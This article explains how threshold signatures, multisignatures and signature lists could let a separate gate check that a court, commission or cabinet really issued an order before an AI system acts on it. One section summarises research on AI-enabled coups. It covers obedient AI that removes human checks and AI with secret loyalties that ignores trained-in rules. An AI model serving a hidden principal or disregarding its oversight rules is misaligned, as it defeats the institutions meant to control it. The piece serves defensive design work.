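# Joint digital signatures for orders that courts, commissions and cabinets give to AI systems

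## Joint orders, digital signatures and AI systems that act on them

A joint digital signature lets several people sign one electronic text so that a computer can check whether enough of the right people took part. Suppose a government agency has an AI system run its database of benefit records. The system answers queries, corrects entries and deletes files when the law requires it. A claimant sues, and the three judges who hear the case decide that the agency must delete 4,000 records it had no right to collect. The system then receives an order to delete them. The order's wording could be the same whether the three judges decided this as a court or one of them (or a person with access to one judge's account) merely wants it. Deletion is final, so somebody or something has to establish which is the case before the system acts.

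An ordinary digital signature proves only that somebody used a particular key, not that a court, commission or cabinet made a decision. Cryptographers have built methods for groups, chiefly threshold signatures and multisignatures. Any large enough part of a group can make a threshold signature under one shared key, while a multisignature combines signatures from separate keys into one. Whether these methods could make an AI system act only on a real decision of such a body depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what counts as a decision.

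### Acts of a body and acts of its members

A collegial body is one whose decisions belong to its members jointly. The US open-meetings statute for federal agencies, reproduced in Environmental Law Reporter's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, applies to agencies headed by a "collegial body composed of two or more individual members", and to any subdivision with authority to act for the agency. For a "meeting" to take place, at least as many members as the agency needs in order to act must deliberate, and their deliberation must settle or lead to the joint conduct of its business. If an agency needs five commissioners to act, an agreement between two of them is neither a meeting under the statute nor a decision of the agency.

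Courts work in a similar way, but a few judges often act for many. Under section 46 of the United States Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three, and a majority of the panel is a quorum, the minimum number of judges who must take part for it to decide. According to the section's historical note, the panel's decision is the court's decision unless the court orders a rehearing before its full bench. Two judges can therefore issue an order for a court with many more members, even if the third judge on the panel thinks the order is wrong. The same words in a private letter from those two judges would not be an order.

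The same judge's signature can carry different weight in different cases. The US Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, has nine judges. Under the United States Code's *Court of International Trade* (2024), a single judge ordinarily exercises the court's whole power in a case, but the chief judge may assign three judges, who decide by majority, if the case raises the constitutionality of a statute or has broad implications for customs law. A program that checks only whether a particular judge signed therefore can't distinguish a complete court order from one of three votes.

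### What a digital signature shows

Each signer has a pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone who has the matching public key can check them. According to the US standards agency NIST, a hash function usually first turns the text, however long, into a short digest, which the signer then signs. Changing one word of the order changes the digest.

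RSA, one of the signature methods that NIST approves, can be shown in a few lines with small numbers. Suppose Judge A's public key is the pair 33 and 3, her private key is 7, and the digest of the deletion order is 4. To sign, she raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature. To verify it, anyone can raise 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If a forger alters the order so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the check fails.

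The forger could sign the altered text if he could work out the 7, and for that he needs the two prime factors of 33. Anybody can find 3 and 11. Nobody knows a practical way, with present computers, to factor a well-chosen number of more than 600 digits, which is the size that real RSA keys have. (The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes signing in general as encrypting the hash with the private key. That is a fair picture of RSA, but other approved methods use different arithmetic. The roles of the two keys stay the same.)

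A public key is a number, and nothing about it shows that it belongs to Judge A. A certificate is a statement, digitally signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person or office. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) explains this using the example of a driver's licence. The State of Iowa stands behind its transport department, which vouches for John Doe. In GPO's case, the software company Adobe stands behind a certificate authority called GeoTrust, which vouches for the Superintendent of Documents.

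That last name refers to an office. The official PDF of section 46, the provision on three-judge panels, carries the Superintendent's signature, dated June 2024. A reader can use the signature to check that the page came from GPO and that nobody has changed it since, but not to find out how many people at GPO approved it or whether they were entitled to. Those details hardly matter for a printing office, but they are most of what a reader wants to know about a court panel's order.

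NIST's *Digital Signatures* says that a signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the text and that nobody modified it afterwards. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. All of this depends on only the signer knowing the private key, an assumption that IEEE's *Digital signatures* states explicitly. If a court kept one key in its registry and used it for every order, whoever controlled that key could produce valid signatures on orders that no judge had seen.

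### Why AI systems raise the question

Courts and commissions managed for a long time without joint digital signatures, partly because people carried out their orders. A records clerk who gets a deletion order from one judge in the panel's name can telephone the other two. She may know that the judge is not on the panel, or that the hearing is next week. If the order looks improper, she can refuse, and if her superiors insist, she can go to the press. An obedient AI system that checks only the login will act for anyone who holds an accepted credential, which in practice gives that person the authority of the whole body.

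Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the general version of this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce to keep the economy going. This spreads power, because these people can stall, refuse or report what they see. AI that can replace them removes the need for their cooperation, and it may be possible to build such AI to put one leader's instructions first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not think this will happen by default, since they expect pressure for systems that follow the law. But leaders have an incentive to push for obedience, correct behaviour in contested cases is hard to specify, and scrutiny drops in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, the military buys AI-controlled robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state,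 with no clear guidance on which comes first. The three are especially concerned about automation inside institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, which are typically collegial bodies.

The argument is a forecast about systems far more capable than those of 2025, as its authors stress, and a reader may doubt the coup scenarios. The point about credentials still holds, because even a system that can only delete database rows on command lacks the clerk's ability to suspect that something is wrong with an order.

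Forethought also sketches remedies, two of which concern who gives the orders. The first keeps the existing chain of command and puts different groups of autonomous weapons under different officers, so that a general could reach a large force only through human subordinates. The second lets large groups of systems act together but requires several people to approve an order before it takes effect, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. This second proposal is very close to a joint signature, though Forethought presents it as preliminary and does not explain how a machine would recognise the approvals. Forethought also warns of systems with secret loyalties, built to serve a hidden principal while appearing to serve the institution. Such a system could disregard any signature rule that it was only trained to respect, which is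 a reason to put the check in separate software that can block the action.

Daniel Filan raised a different objection when he interviewed Davidson about the report in episode 46 of his podcast, AXRP. Davidson had said that a head of state could replace officials with AI systems that follow instructions "with far fewer qualms", and he favoured systems that follow the law instead. Filan answered that the law is often unclear. The US Constitution provides for an army and a navy, for instance, but he was only about 90% sure that it permits an air force. Davidson largely accepted the point. He suggested that an AI system might follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court's judges would make if they were being reasonable, and he warned that automating a government builds in some answer to these disputes even if nobody chose it.

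Joint signatures are of modest help in this exchange. If a court can sign its orders verifiably, the system can wait for the ruling itself, at least when there is time for one. But signatures cannot rank the authorities. If a court and a cabinet send properly signed orders that conflict, a legal rule must determine which one prevails.

Another approach is to involve a collegial body before the system runs. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026, on the website of the Institute for Law & AI) proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, and prohibit the use of AI in them by default. Narrow AI systems and testing would be exempt. For any other use in these areas, the president would submit a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its authorised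 users and the modifications allowed later. Congress would negotiate and amend the proposal, then pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment. Federal employees who wilfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties.

The reasoning resembles Forethought's. Soldiers and civil servants have good reason to resist abuses because they have their own values and a duty to obey the law, and they lack the president's legal protections. The Senate confirms only top officials because approving every employee would leave it little time for anything else, and because one bad employee can do only limited harm. But a single AI system might do the work of a whole department, in which case its design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head. O'Keefe has argued elsewhere for AI systems that follow the law, but thinks that following the law would not be enough,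 since a clever system can find gaps in the law and whatever it does there is legal by definition.

The scheme depends on Congress, which is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe grants this and proposes a new congressional office with technical staff for both parties, but admits that such resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". Even if the scheme worked, it would govern which systems the government may run, and would not by itself authenticate the orders those systems later receive. But a law that approves a deployment could also name the body whose orders the system must obey and state how many of its members have to sign.

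### Three bodies and four tests

How hard that is to write down depends on the body. Three examples cover most of the difficulties.

The court has nine judges and sits in panels of three, modeled on the three-judge trials at the Court of International Trade. The chief judge picks the panel, and two of its members can decide. The nine judges can form 84 panels, and each judge belongs to 28 of them.

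The commission has nine members and a quorum of five. It might be an electoral commission that orders an AI system to strike names from the voter roll. Each member is entitled to attend and vote on every matter except those in which they have a conflict of interest.

The cabinet rarely votes. Ministers talk, the prime minister sums up what they have agreed, and an official writes it down. Some ministers may have said nothing, and others may have argued against the result before giving way.

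A signing scheme for courts, commissions and cabinets must reproduce both the quorum and the voting rule. Suppose that five commissioners attend and a decision needs a majority of those present. Three votes in favour are enough, but three signatures on the order don't prove that a quorum was present, since those three members could have signed without the others there. A cabinet poses a different problem because it has no votes to count. If the prime minister alone signs the agreed conclusion, one person's key is again enough to command the AI system.

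The scheme must also handle dissent. A commissioner who attends and votes no still counts toward the quorum, and the order may be invalid without her, but nobody should be able to present her signature as agreement. Bodies also differ in whether outsiders may learn how each member voted.

Recusal is the third test. A judge with a personal interest in a case must step aside from it, and her key must then be invalid for that case but remain valid for all her others. The remaining two judges can often continue. In an opinion that FindLaw hosts, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held to its view that two judges may decide a case when the third member of the panel becomes unable to take part. *Irregular Panels* (Jordan, 2009) describes the federal courts' traditional approach as accepting panels that have lost an authorised judge and rejecting those that include an unauthorised one.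 A signing scheme that followed this practice would tolerate missing signatures up to a point, but would never count a signature from outside the panel towards the required number.

Finally, members change. Judges die or retire, commissioners' terms run out, and a whole cabinet can leave office in a day. An order that a commissioner helped to sign in March should still verify after she leaves in April. But her key should not work for signing a new order in May, even if she kept a copy of the key and backdates the order to March.

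## How several people can sign one order

In the benefits case, two of the three judges can order the deletion of the 4,000 records. Suppose Judges A and C agree and Judge B does not. A and C can send two ordinary signatures side by side (a signature list), merge them into a multisignature, or use their shares of a single panel key to make a threshold signature. In each case, the result must be checked by a gate, which is separate software that can block the AI system's action. The method determines how much this check can reveal about who agreed.

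### Signature lists

Each judge holds an ordinary key pair and signs the same text. The judges exchange only the text, so one can sign on Monday and another on Wednesday. The gate looks up their public keys on a roster, an authenticated list of whose keys count for this order, then checks each signature separately and counts the valid ones. These checks show who signed and whose signature is missing.

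*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) treats having each member sign with their own key as the simplest baseline for firms that hold digital assets for clients and want several people to approve each transfer. This method needs no new cryptography, and members can keep their keys in standard hardware modules that sign without ever releasing the key. But a thief who steals enough members' keys can sign for the whole body, and a stolen key works until someone removes it from the roster.

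Anyone who forwards the order can drop a signature from the list. If all three judges sign and a clerk removes one signature, the other two still verify. If it matters who took part, the order's text should name the participants, so that every signature covers the names.

A list of signatures grows with each signer but stays small. With Ed25519, a widely used modern method, a signature takes 64 bytes, so nine commissioners produce 576 bytes. Signatures are much larger with ML-DSA, the main US standard designed to resist quantum computers. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives its three signature sizes as 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes. Nine signatures of the middle size take 29,781 bytes, less than a typical photograph. A court that issues a few thousand orders a year can ignore these sizes. They matter more for blockchains, where many computers store and check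 every transaction, and much of the work on merging signatures comes from that field.

### Multisignatures

Many multisignatures and threshold signatures build on Schnorr signatures, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, because these can be added together. A small example uses powers of 2 and their remainders after division by 23. The eleventh power of 2 is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1, so the remainders repeat every eleven steps and an exponent of 13 gives the same remainder as an exponent of 2. Exponents therefore matter only modulo 11. Real systems use a group of more than 2^250 elements in place of these eleven remainders, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a power to its exponent.

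Let Judge A's private key be 3. Her public key is 2^3 = 8. To sign, she picks a random one-time number, called a nonce, say 4, and computes R = 2^4 = 16. Her software then hashes R, her public key and the order into a number called the challenge, say 3. Her response is the nonce plus the challenge times the private key, 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The signature is the pair (16, 2). The gate verifies it by comparing 2^2 = 4 with 16 × 8^3 = 8,192, which also leaves a remainder of 4.

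She must never use the same nonce twice. If she signs another order with nonce 4 and its challenge is 5, her response is 4 + 5 × 3 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Anyone with both signatures can subtract the responses (8 − 2 = 6) and divide by the difference between the challenges (5 − 3 = 2) to get her private key, 3.

Judge C has the private key 5, so his public key is 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Multiplying this by A's public key, 8, gives 72, which is 3 modulo 23. That is also 2^8 modulo 23, the public key for the combined private key 3 + 5 = 8. If A and C add their responses to a common challenge, the sum verifies under the joint public key 3, and neither reveals a private key.

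But a dishonest C can arrange to sign alone for "A and C". He waits until A has published 8, then announces 4 as his public key instead of 9. The joint key becomes 8 × 4 = 32, which reduces to 9. That is C's original public key, so he knows its exponent, 5. With real key sizes he would not know the private key for 4, but he doesn't need it. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack. One defence is to make every member prove that they know their own private key. Another is to raise each public key to a power that depends on a hash of all the keys. Any key C chose to cancel A's would then change the powers too, so the keys would not cancel.

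MuSig2 uses the second defence. *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022) specifies it for Bitcoin. Anyone can compute the joint public key from the members' ordinary public keys without asking the members. Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each signer sends out the public halves of two fresh nonces, which can happen before the order is written. In the second, each sends a partial signature, and the sum of these is one ordinary Schnorr signature. A third party may collect these messages. A dishonest collector can make the signing fail but cannot forge a signature, even if it colludes with all but one of the signers.

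An outsider who sees only the joint key and the signature cannot tell that several people were involved. But the gate builds the joint key from the roster, so a valid signature shows that every judge in that key signed. If B refuses, the joint key of A, B and C cannot be used, and A and C have to sign under a joint key for the two of them. The panel has four acceptable sets of signers, the three pairs and the full bench. A commission of nine that requires at least five signatures has 256, so the order would have to name its signers and the gate would compute the matching key when the order arrives.

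BLS signatures, which Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham introduced in 2001, need no rounds because they use no nonces. Each signer raises the hashed order to the power of their private key. If the hash is 4, as in the earlier RSA example, A computes 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and C computes 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves 12. The product of 18 and 12 is 216, which leaves 9. The combined private key 8 would have made the same signature, since 4^8 also leaves 9. Real BLS runs on special curves with an operation called a pairing, which lets the gate confirm that the signature and the joint public key contain the same exponent without having access to that exponent.

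Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) describe a way to combine BLS signatures on one text that resists rogue keys without requiring proofs from members. The verifier needs the short multisignature, the short joint key and the text. BLS is more convenient than MuSig2 for judges who are rarely online at the same time, since each can sign alone and a clerk can merge the results later. The paper, *Compact Multi-Signatures for Smaller Blockchains*, proposes merging to save space, but a gate that holds the roster gains little from this over a plain list of signatures. The other main benefit of merging is that outsiders who see only the joint key cannot read the members' names from it.

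### Splitting one key among the members

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir described a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the company's key makes misuse easy, but requiring all of them to take part in every signature is inconvenient. Shamir proposed giving each executive a card with a piece of the key. A signing device could rebuild the key from any three cards for long enough to sign one cheque. Yvo Desmedt's *Society and Group Oriented Cryptography* (1987) made cryptography for groups a subject in its own right. It pointed out that messages often go to or come from a group, such as a board of directors, while the cryptography of the time suited individuals. Shamir's device had a weakness, because it briefly held the whole key. Desmedt and others then worked on threshold signatures, which a group can produce without ever assembling the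 key.

Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line but one does not. If the panel's private key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is 7 + 3z, again modulo 11. Judge A receives the line's value at z = 1, which is 10. Judge B receives the value at z = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11, and Judge C receives the value at z = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11. These values are their key shares. The private key is the value at z = 0, which nobody receives. Judge A learns nothing about the key from her share alone, because each of the eleven possible keys lies on exactly one line through her point. If five of nine members must cooperate, the line becomes a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. The method works for any rule of the form "any t of n", but rules that give some members more weight or a veto need a richer access structure (the full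 list of which sets of members may sign).

Two judges recover the secret by multiplying each share by a number called its Lagrange weight and adding the results modulo 11. The weights depend only on whose shares are in use. For A and C, at positions 1 and 3, A's weight is 3/(3 − 1) and C's is 1/(1 − 3). Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. A's weight is therefore 18, which equals 7 modulo 11, and C's is −6, which equals 5. The sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret. For A and B, the weights are 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 also leaves 7.

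A threshold Schnorr signature does this calculation inside the signature, so nobody ever computes the 7. The panel's public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. A and C sign as follows:

1. A picks the nonce 4 and publishes 2^4 = 16. C picks 6 and publishes 2^6 = 64, or 18. The product of the two is 288, so R = 12.
2. Both hash R, the panel's public key and the order, and get the same challenge, say 3.
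3. A adds her nonce to the challenge times her weight times her share: 4 + 3 × 7 × 10 = 214, or 5. C does the same: 6 + 3 × 5 × 5 = 81, or 4. These are the partial signatures.
4. Anyone can add the two. The sum is 9, and the panel's signature is (12, 9).
5. The gate compares 2^9 = 512, which leaves 6, with 12 × 13^3 = 26,364, which also leaves 6, and accepts.

Suppose A and B had signed instead, with the same two nonces and the same challenge. A's partial signature would be 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, or 9, and B's would be 6 + 3 × 10 × 2 = 66, or 0. The sum is again 9, so the signature is still (12, 9). The gate can check that enough shares were used, but not whose they were. That may suit a body that keeps its votes secret. But if C had a conflict of interest and should have stepped aside, the signature would not show that he took part.

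### FROST

The best documented threshold version of Schnorr signing is FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in enough detail for programmers to implement.

Members need their shares before they can sign. A trusted dealer can pick the key, draw the polynomial and send each member a share in private. In Paul Feldman's method for checking the dealer's work, the dealer also publishes a power of 2 for each number in the polynomial, here 2^7 = 13 and 2^3 = 8. C, whose share is 5, computes 2^5 and 13 × 8^3 = 6,656. Both leave 9, so his share is on the same line as everyone else's. Members cannot tell from this check whether the dealer deleted the key afterwards, and a dealer who kept a copy could sign for the panel alone.

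In distributed key generation, the members share the dealer's work. A picks the line 2 + z, B picks 4 + 5z and C picks 1 + 8z. Each judge sends the other two their values on that line. A ends up with 3 from her own line, 9 from B's and 9 from C's. These add up to 21, which is 10 modulo 11, the same share as before. The three lines add up to 7 + 14z, which is 7 + 3z modulo 11. The panel's key is still 7, but each judge knows only the part they contributed. All of them must commit to their numbers before seeing anyone else's, or the last to choose could steer the result. Connolly and colleagues give instructions for the dealer and leave distributed key generation to other specifications.

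A coordinator, which could be the court registry's server or one judge's computer, then runs the signing. It picks at least t members. In the first round, each of them generates a "hiding" nonce and a "binding" nonce and sends the coordinator the corresponding public values. In the second round, the coordinator sends them the order and the full list of public values. Each member's software confirms that its own values are on the list, then hashes the group's public key, the order, the whole list and the member's number to get a binding factor. The nonce it uses to sign is the hiding nonce plus the binding factor times the binding nonce. The software computes the partial signature as in the example and deletes both nonces. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the total.

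Each member uses two nonces, instead of the one that A and C each used in the example, to prevent a forgery that works when members sign several orders at once. Suppose C wants a false order and A is signing two harmless ones with him. In each session A publishes the value for her nonce first. C multiplies A's two values together, includes a nonce of his own and computes the challenge that the false order would have. If that challenge is 8, he tries nonces for the harmless orders until their challenges add up to 8, such as 3 and 5.

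A's nonces are 4 and 9, and her weight times her share is 70. She returns 4 + 3 × 70 = 214, or 5 modulo 11, for one order and 9 + 5 × 70 = 359, or 7, for the other. These add up to 12, or 1. For the false order she would have returned (4 + 9) + 8 × 70 = 573, which is also 1, so C can add his own part to get a valid signature on an order A never saw. With real key sizes he needs many parallel sessions instead of two, but the search is still practical, and the attack broke earlier two-round schemes.

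Binding factors prevent this attack. Whenever C changes one of his values, the list changes, and so do A's binding factor and the nonce she uses. C computed his challenge for the false order from her old nonces, so it no longer fits. In MuSig2, each signer sends two nonces for the same reason.

FROST can produce a normal 64-byte Ed25519 signature, which existing software can verify just as it would a single signer's. According to Connolly and colleagues, the coordinator does not need to be trustworthy. FROST is meant to withstand a corrupt coordinator together with up to t − 1 corrupt members. But the coordinator sees who took part, so a body that wants to keep its signers secret has to trust whoever runs it. Some newer schemes hide the signers from the public but let a designated person trace them.

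A FROST signing session fails if any member who joined it sends a wrong partial signature or none at all. The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong one and start again without that person, and a wrapper called ROAST automates this. Restarting delays a three-judge panel by a few minutes. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that members check what they are asked to sign, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". A judge's own device therefore has to show her the order. If she approves a summary on the registry's screen instead, her partial signature can end up on a text she has never read.

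### Where the standards stand

FROST is public and well studied, but its specification is informational and, as Connolly and colleagues write in it, "is not a standard". The US process for threshold methods is at an early stage. NIST released its final call on 20 January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites teams to submit threshold versions of methods that NIST has standardised (class N) and of others that it has not (class S). Teams first present a preview and later submit a full package, which must contain a technical specification, open-source code, an experimental evaluation and notes on patents.

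NIST's timetable for collecting threshold schemes has slipped. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandão, 2026) announced previews for January, April and June and submission packages for October, but the second round of preview talks took place in July and the third ran from 30 September into October. NIST lists 60 preview write-ups from the three rounds, including FROST, several other threshold Schnorr schemes and threshold BLS, and intends to confirm the package deadlines only after the third round. It will then report on the submissions, and according to Brandão and Peralta the report may include recommendations for future processes. A court that wanted threshold signatures in 2026 could use a NIST-approved signature format, but would have no NIST-approved method for a group to produce the signature.

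Quantum computers make the choice of signature method harder, because a large enough one could recover private keys from the public keys of RSA, Schnorr and BLS. That would also break FROST and MuSig2. According to Porechna, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the federal government's high-value and high-impact systems to move to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. A benefits agency that builds a gate now may have to replace its signature method within five years.

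Switching a signature list to ML-DSA is simple, since each member gets an ML-DSA key and the roster lists the new keys. Switching a multisignature is harder, because ML-DSA has no built-in method comparable to BLS's for merging signatures, as *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* notes.

Threshold versions of ML-DSA exist, but its design makes threshold signing harder. An ML-DSA response has the same form as a Schnorr response, a nonce plus a challenge times a secret, but with long lists of small numbers instead of single numbers. Because the numbers must stay small, some responses would leak information about the secret. The signer therefore tests each attempt and starts again if it is unsafe. One test uses part of the private key. A single signer can run it instantly, but members who hold only shares of the key have to compute it jointly without revealing their shares,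 which takes extra rounds of messages.

According to Kao and Chang's *TALUS* (2026), the Quorus scheme handles many members but needs 16 to 29 rounds for a signature, while Efficient Threshold ML-DSA needs three rounds per attempt and works only for a handful of members. A January preprint, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), reports that for thresholds from 9 to 32, no known scheme had combined standard-size signatures, a practical success rate and compatibility with the ML-DSA standard. Thresholds of two judges out of three or five commissioners out of nine are below that range.

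Kao and Chang's scheme, TALUS, moves the awkward test out of signing. Members prepare nonces in advance and keep only those that would pass the test whatever the secret is, about 32% of them at the middle security level. Signing then takes one round with a trusted hardware enclave, or two rounds without one. But every signature leaks a little about the key. Kao and Chang prove that for any scheme that adds up members' nonces in this way and follows the standard, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion signatures. They require a new key after roughly 16,000.

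A court that signs 2,000 orders a year would reach that limit in eight years, which is tolerable. The version without special hardware is more awkward, because for a threshold of T members, 2T − 1 must contribute to each nonce. If the threshold is five out of nine commissioners, all nine must contribute, including any who are absent or opposed. They can do this ahead of time, but opponents could still refuse. No court should rely on TALUS yet, because it is new work by two people at one company. The current version replaces an earlier preprint and refers to cryptanalysis that appeared at the same time, and the strength that can be proved without modelling assumptions is well below the usual target.

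The other standard family, hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA, is even harder to split. Hash functions are designed to destroy any simple relation between input and output, so shares that add up before hashing no longer add up afterwards. Porechna cites a 2026 result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that members would have to compute the hash function jointly, which would be impractical. NIST's list nevertheless includes two hash-based entries, Haystack and TALH.

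### A threshold without a threshold signature

Porechna's proposal avoids the difficulty by having members sign with ordinary keys of any type. They separately produce a "seal" from secret-shared numbers, and the gate acts only if both the signatures and the seal are valid.

To prepare a seal, the members jointly generate two secret numbers in advance, much as in distributed key generation, and each keeps a share of both. When an order arrives, everyone hashes it to a number x. The seal is the first secret times x, plus the second. Let the first secret be 7, with the familiar shares 10, 2 and 5, and the second be 4, with shares 5, 6 and 7. If x is 3, the seal is 7 × 3 + 4 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. A computes 10 × 3 + 5 = 35, which reduces to 2, and C computes 5 × 3 + 7 = 22, which reduces to 0. The gate combines these results using the members' weights of 7 and 5, and gets 7 × 2 + 5 × 0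 = 14, which also reduces to 3. Members reveal their shares when they approve, and the gate compares them with commitments recorded at setup, so it needs no secret of its own. Because approval reveals the shares, each pair of secrets serves for only one order. Porechna estimates that 20 members could prepare 10,000 pairs with about 12 megabytes of traffic per member.

A thief who steals two judges' signing keys can satisfy a gate that only counts signatures. In this scheme the thief also needs the judges' shares. However, if both judges have already approved something with a pair of secrets that the gate has not yet marked as used, their shares for that pair are public and the thief can reuse them. The shares are only worth having as a second factor if members store them separately from their keys, since a judge who keeps both on one laptop loses both when it is stolen.

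Porechna concedes that standard software could not check the result as a signature. This is a drawback for digital assets, whose existing networks accept only their own signature formats, but it matters less for an AI system, where the gate is custom software. Porechna also concedes that the method reveals to the gate who approved, which is an advantage wherever a court has to show who decided. The proposal comes from a company researcher, and the published demonstration ran only small groups (two of three and three of five) with signatures that are not post-quantum. Porechna notes that bribing or coercing enough members defeats the method, which is also true of the other methods.

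For most courts and commissions, a plain list of signatures seems the better starting point. It already works with post-quantum keys and shows the gate who signed. A threshold signature justifies its added complexity mainly when the body wants to hide who signed, or when the gate must keep using the same public key as members change.

| | Signature list | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
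| Size | 64 bytes per signer with Ed25519, 3,309 with mid-level ML-DSA | One signature: 64 bytes with MuSig2, usually 48 or 96 with BLS, plus the signers' names if the set varies | One signature: 64 bytes with FROST on Ed25519 |
| Visibility of signers | The gate can identify each signer | The gate knows the set of signers; outsiders with only the joint key do not | The gate can tell only that at least t shares were used; a FROST coordinator knows whose |
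| Setup | Each member makes a key, and the roster lists it | The same, plus a joint key that anyone can compute | A trusted dealer or distributed key generation |
| Interaction when signing | None | Two rounds with MuSig2, none with BLS | Two rounds with FROST |
| When a member changes | Update the roster | Update the roster and compute new joint keys | Give the new group fresh shares of the same key (resharing), or create a new key |

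## What a member's signature on a joint decision means

Whether an outvoted judge has to sign the panel's order depends on the country. If Judge B thinks an agency should keep its 4,000 records, but Judges A and C outvote her, she has to sign the deletion order in Germany. In Austria, she has to sign it only if she presides over the panel. In a US federal appeals court, the clerk signs the judgment for all three judges.

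These rules differ because a signature on a joint decision can mean agreement, participation or certification. Agreement means the member voted for the decision. Participation means she helped make it, however she voted, and that the text records it correctly. Certification means an official, who need not have had a vote, confirms what the body decided.

A valid threshold signature proves that enough shares were used to sign a particular text, but not why the members signed. Cryptographers who design signatures for groups usually have agreement in mind. In Shamir's example, executives sign a cheque because they want the company to pay it, and Porechna writes of members who approve a transfer. But members could also sign to confirm that they attended. The body's rules determine what a signature means, so whoever sets up the gate has to know those rules.

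### Judges who sign what they voted against

Section 315 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure requires the judges who took part in a decision to sign the judgment. The duty depends on taking part, so it also covers a judge who was outvoted. The Munich appeal court explains the purpose of the signatures in *Tatbestandsberichtigung nach Wechsel des Einzelrichters zur Staatsanwaltschaft* (OLG München, 2025). Each judge checks that the written version matches what the panel decided, and the signatures show outsiders that it does. B's signature on the deletion order would mean roughly "this is what the three of us decided", which she can truthfully say even if she thinks the decision was wrong.

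German courts require signatures only from the judges who took part in the decision. In *5 AZB 20/19* (2019), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered a complaint from a lawyer who had lost an appeal in Munich. Two lay judges had sat with the presiding judge at the last hearing, in December 2018. The lawyer argued that the judgment also needed the signatures of two other lay judges, who had sat at a hearing in February that led only to an interim judgment. The court disagreed because those two had no part in the final decision.

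She also objected that one lay judge, listed as J. P., had signed as H. P. The court replied that this would matter only if Munich had both a J. P. and an H. P. as lay judges, and that Bavarians often use the two initials interchangeably (presumably because a Johann is often called Hans). A roster that ties each key to one person would avoid that argument. But signatures from everyone who took part do not prove that the right people took part. The lawyer also complained that the court's allocation plan might have assigned the case to other lay judges. The Federal Labour Court refused to consider this complaint because it belonged in a different kind of appeal.

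Under section 315, if a judge cannot sign, the presiding judge notes the reason below the judgment. If the presiding judge cannot sign, the oldest of the other judges writes the note. Social courts have a parallel rule, which the Federal Social Court ruled on in 1997. According to the headnote in HVBG's *Unterschrift der Berufsrichter unter Urteil* (1998), a signature or the note replacing it documents that the decision was made lawfully. A higher court examines the stated reason only if a party claims that it was arbitrary.

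A long illness is a good reason for such a note, but a new job often isn't. According to OLG München, the prevailing view is that a judge who moves to another panel, or to another court in the same German state, can still sign a judgment she helped to make. That view doesn't extend to new decisions in the case. In the Munich dispute, a judge sitting alone had dismissed a claim and then joined the public prosecutor's office. The claimant wanted one sentence in the judgment's account of the facts corrected. The appeal court held that nobody could do this any longer, because a correction is a separate decision and the judge had lost his authority to make one.

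A German court's roster therefore could not simply disable a judge's key on the day she leaves the panel, because she would still need it to confirm what she had already decided. A backdated order signed with that key would look the same as a genuine one, so the gate would need a separate record, made before she left, of which decisions she had taken part in.

### How a panel signs electronically

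Under section 130b of the same code, the people responsible for a document in an electronic court file add their names at the end and each attach a qualified electronic signature instead of signing by hand. This is the strictest grade of electronic signature in EU law and requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A panel of three needs three signatures. One threshold signature under a panel key would not satisfy the section, because under EU law only a natural person can have a qualified signature.

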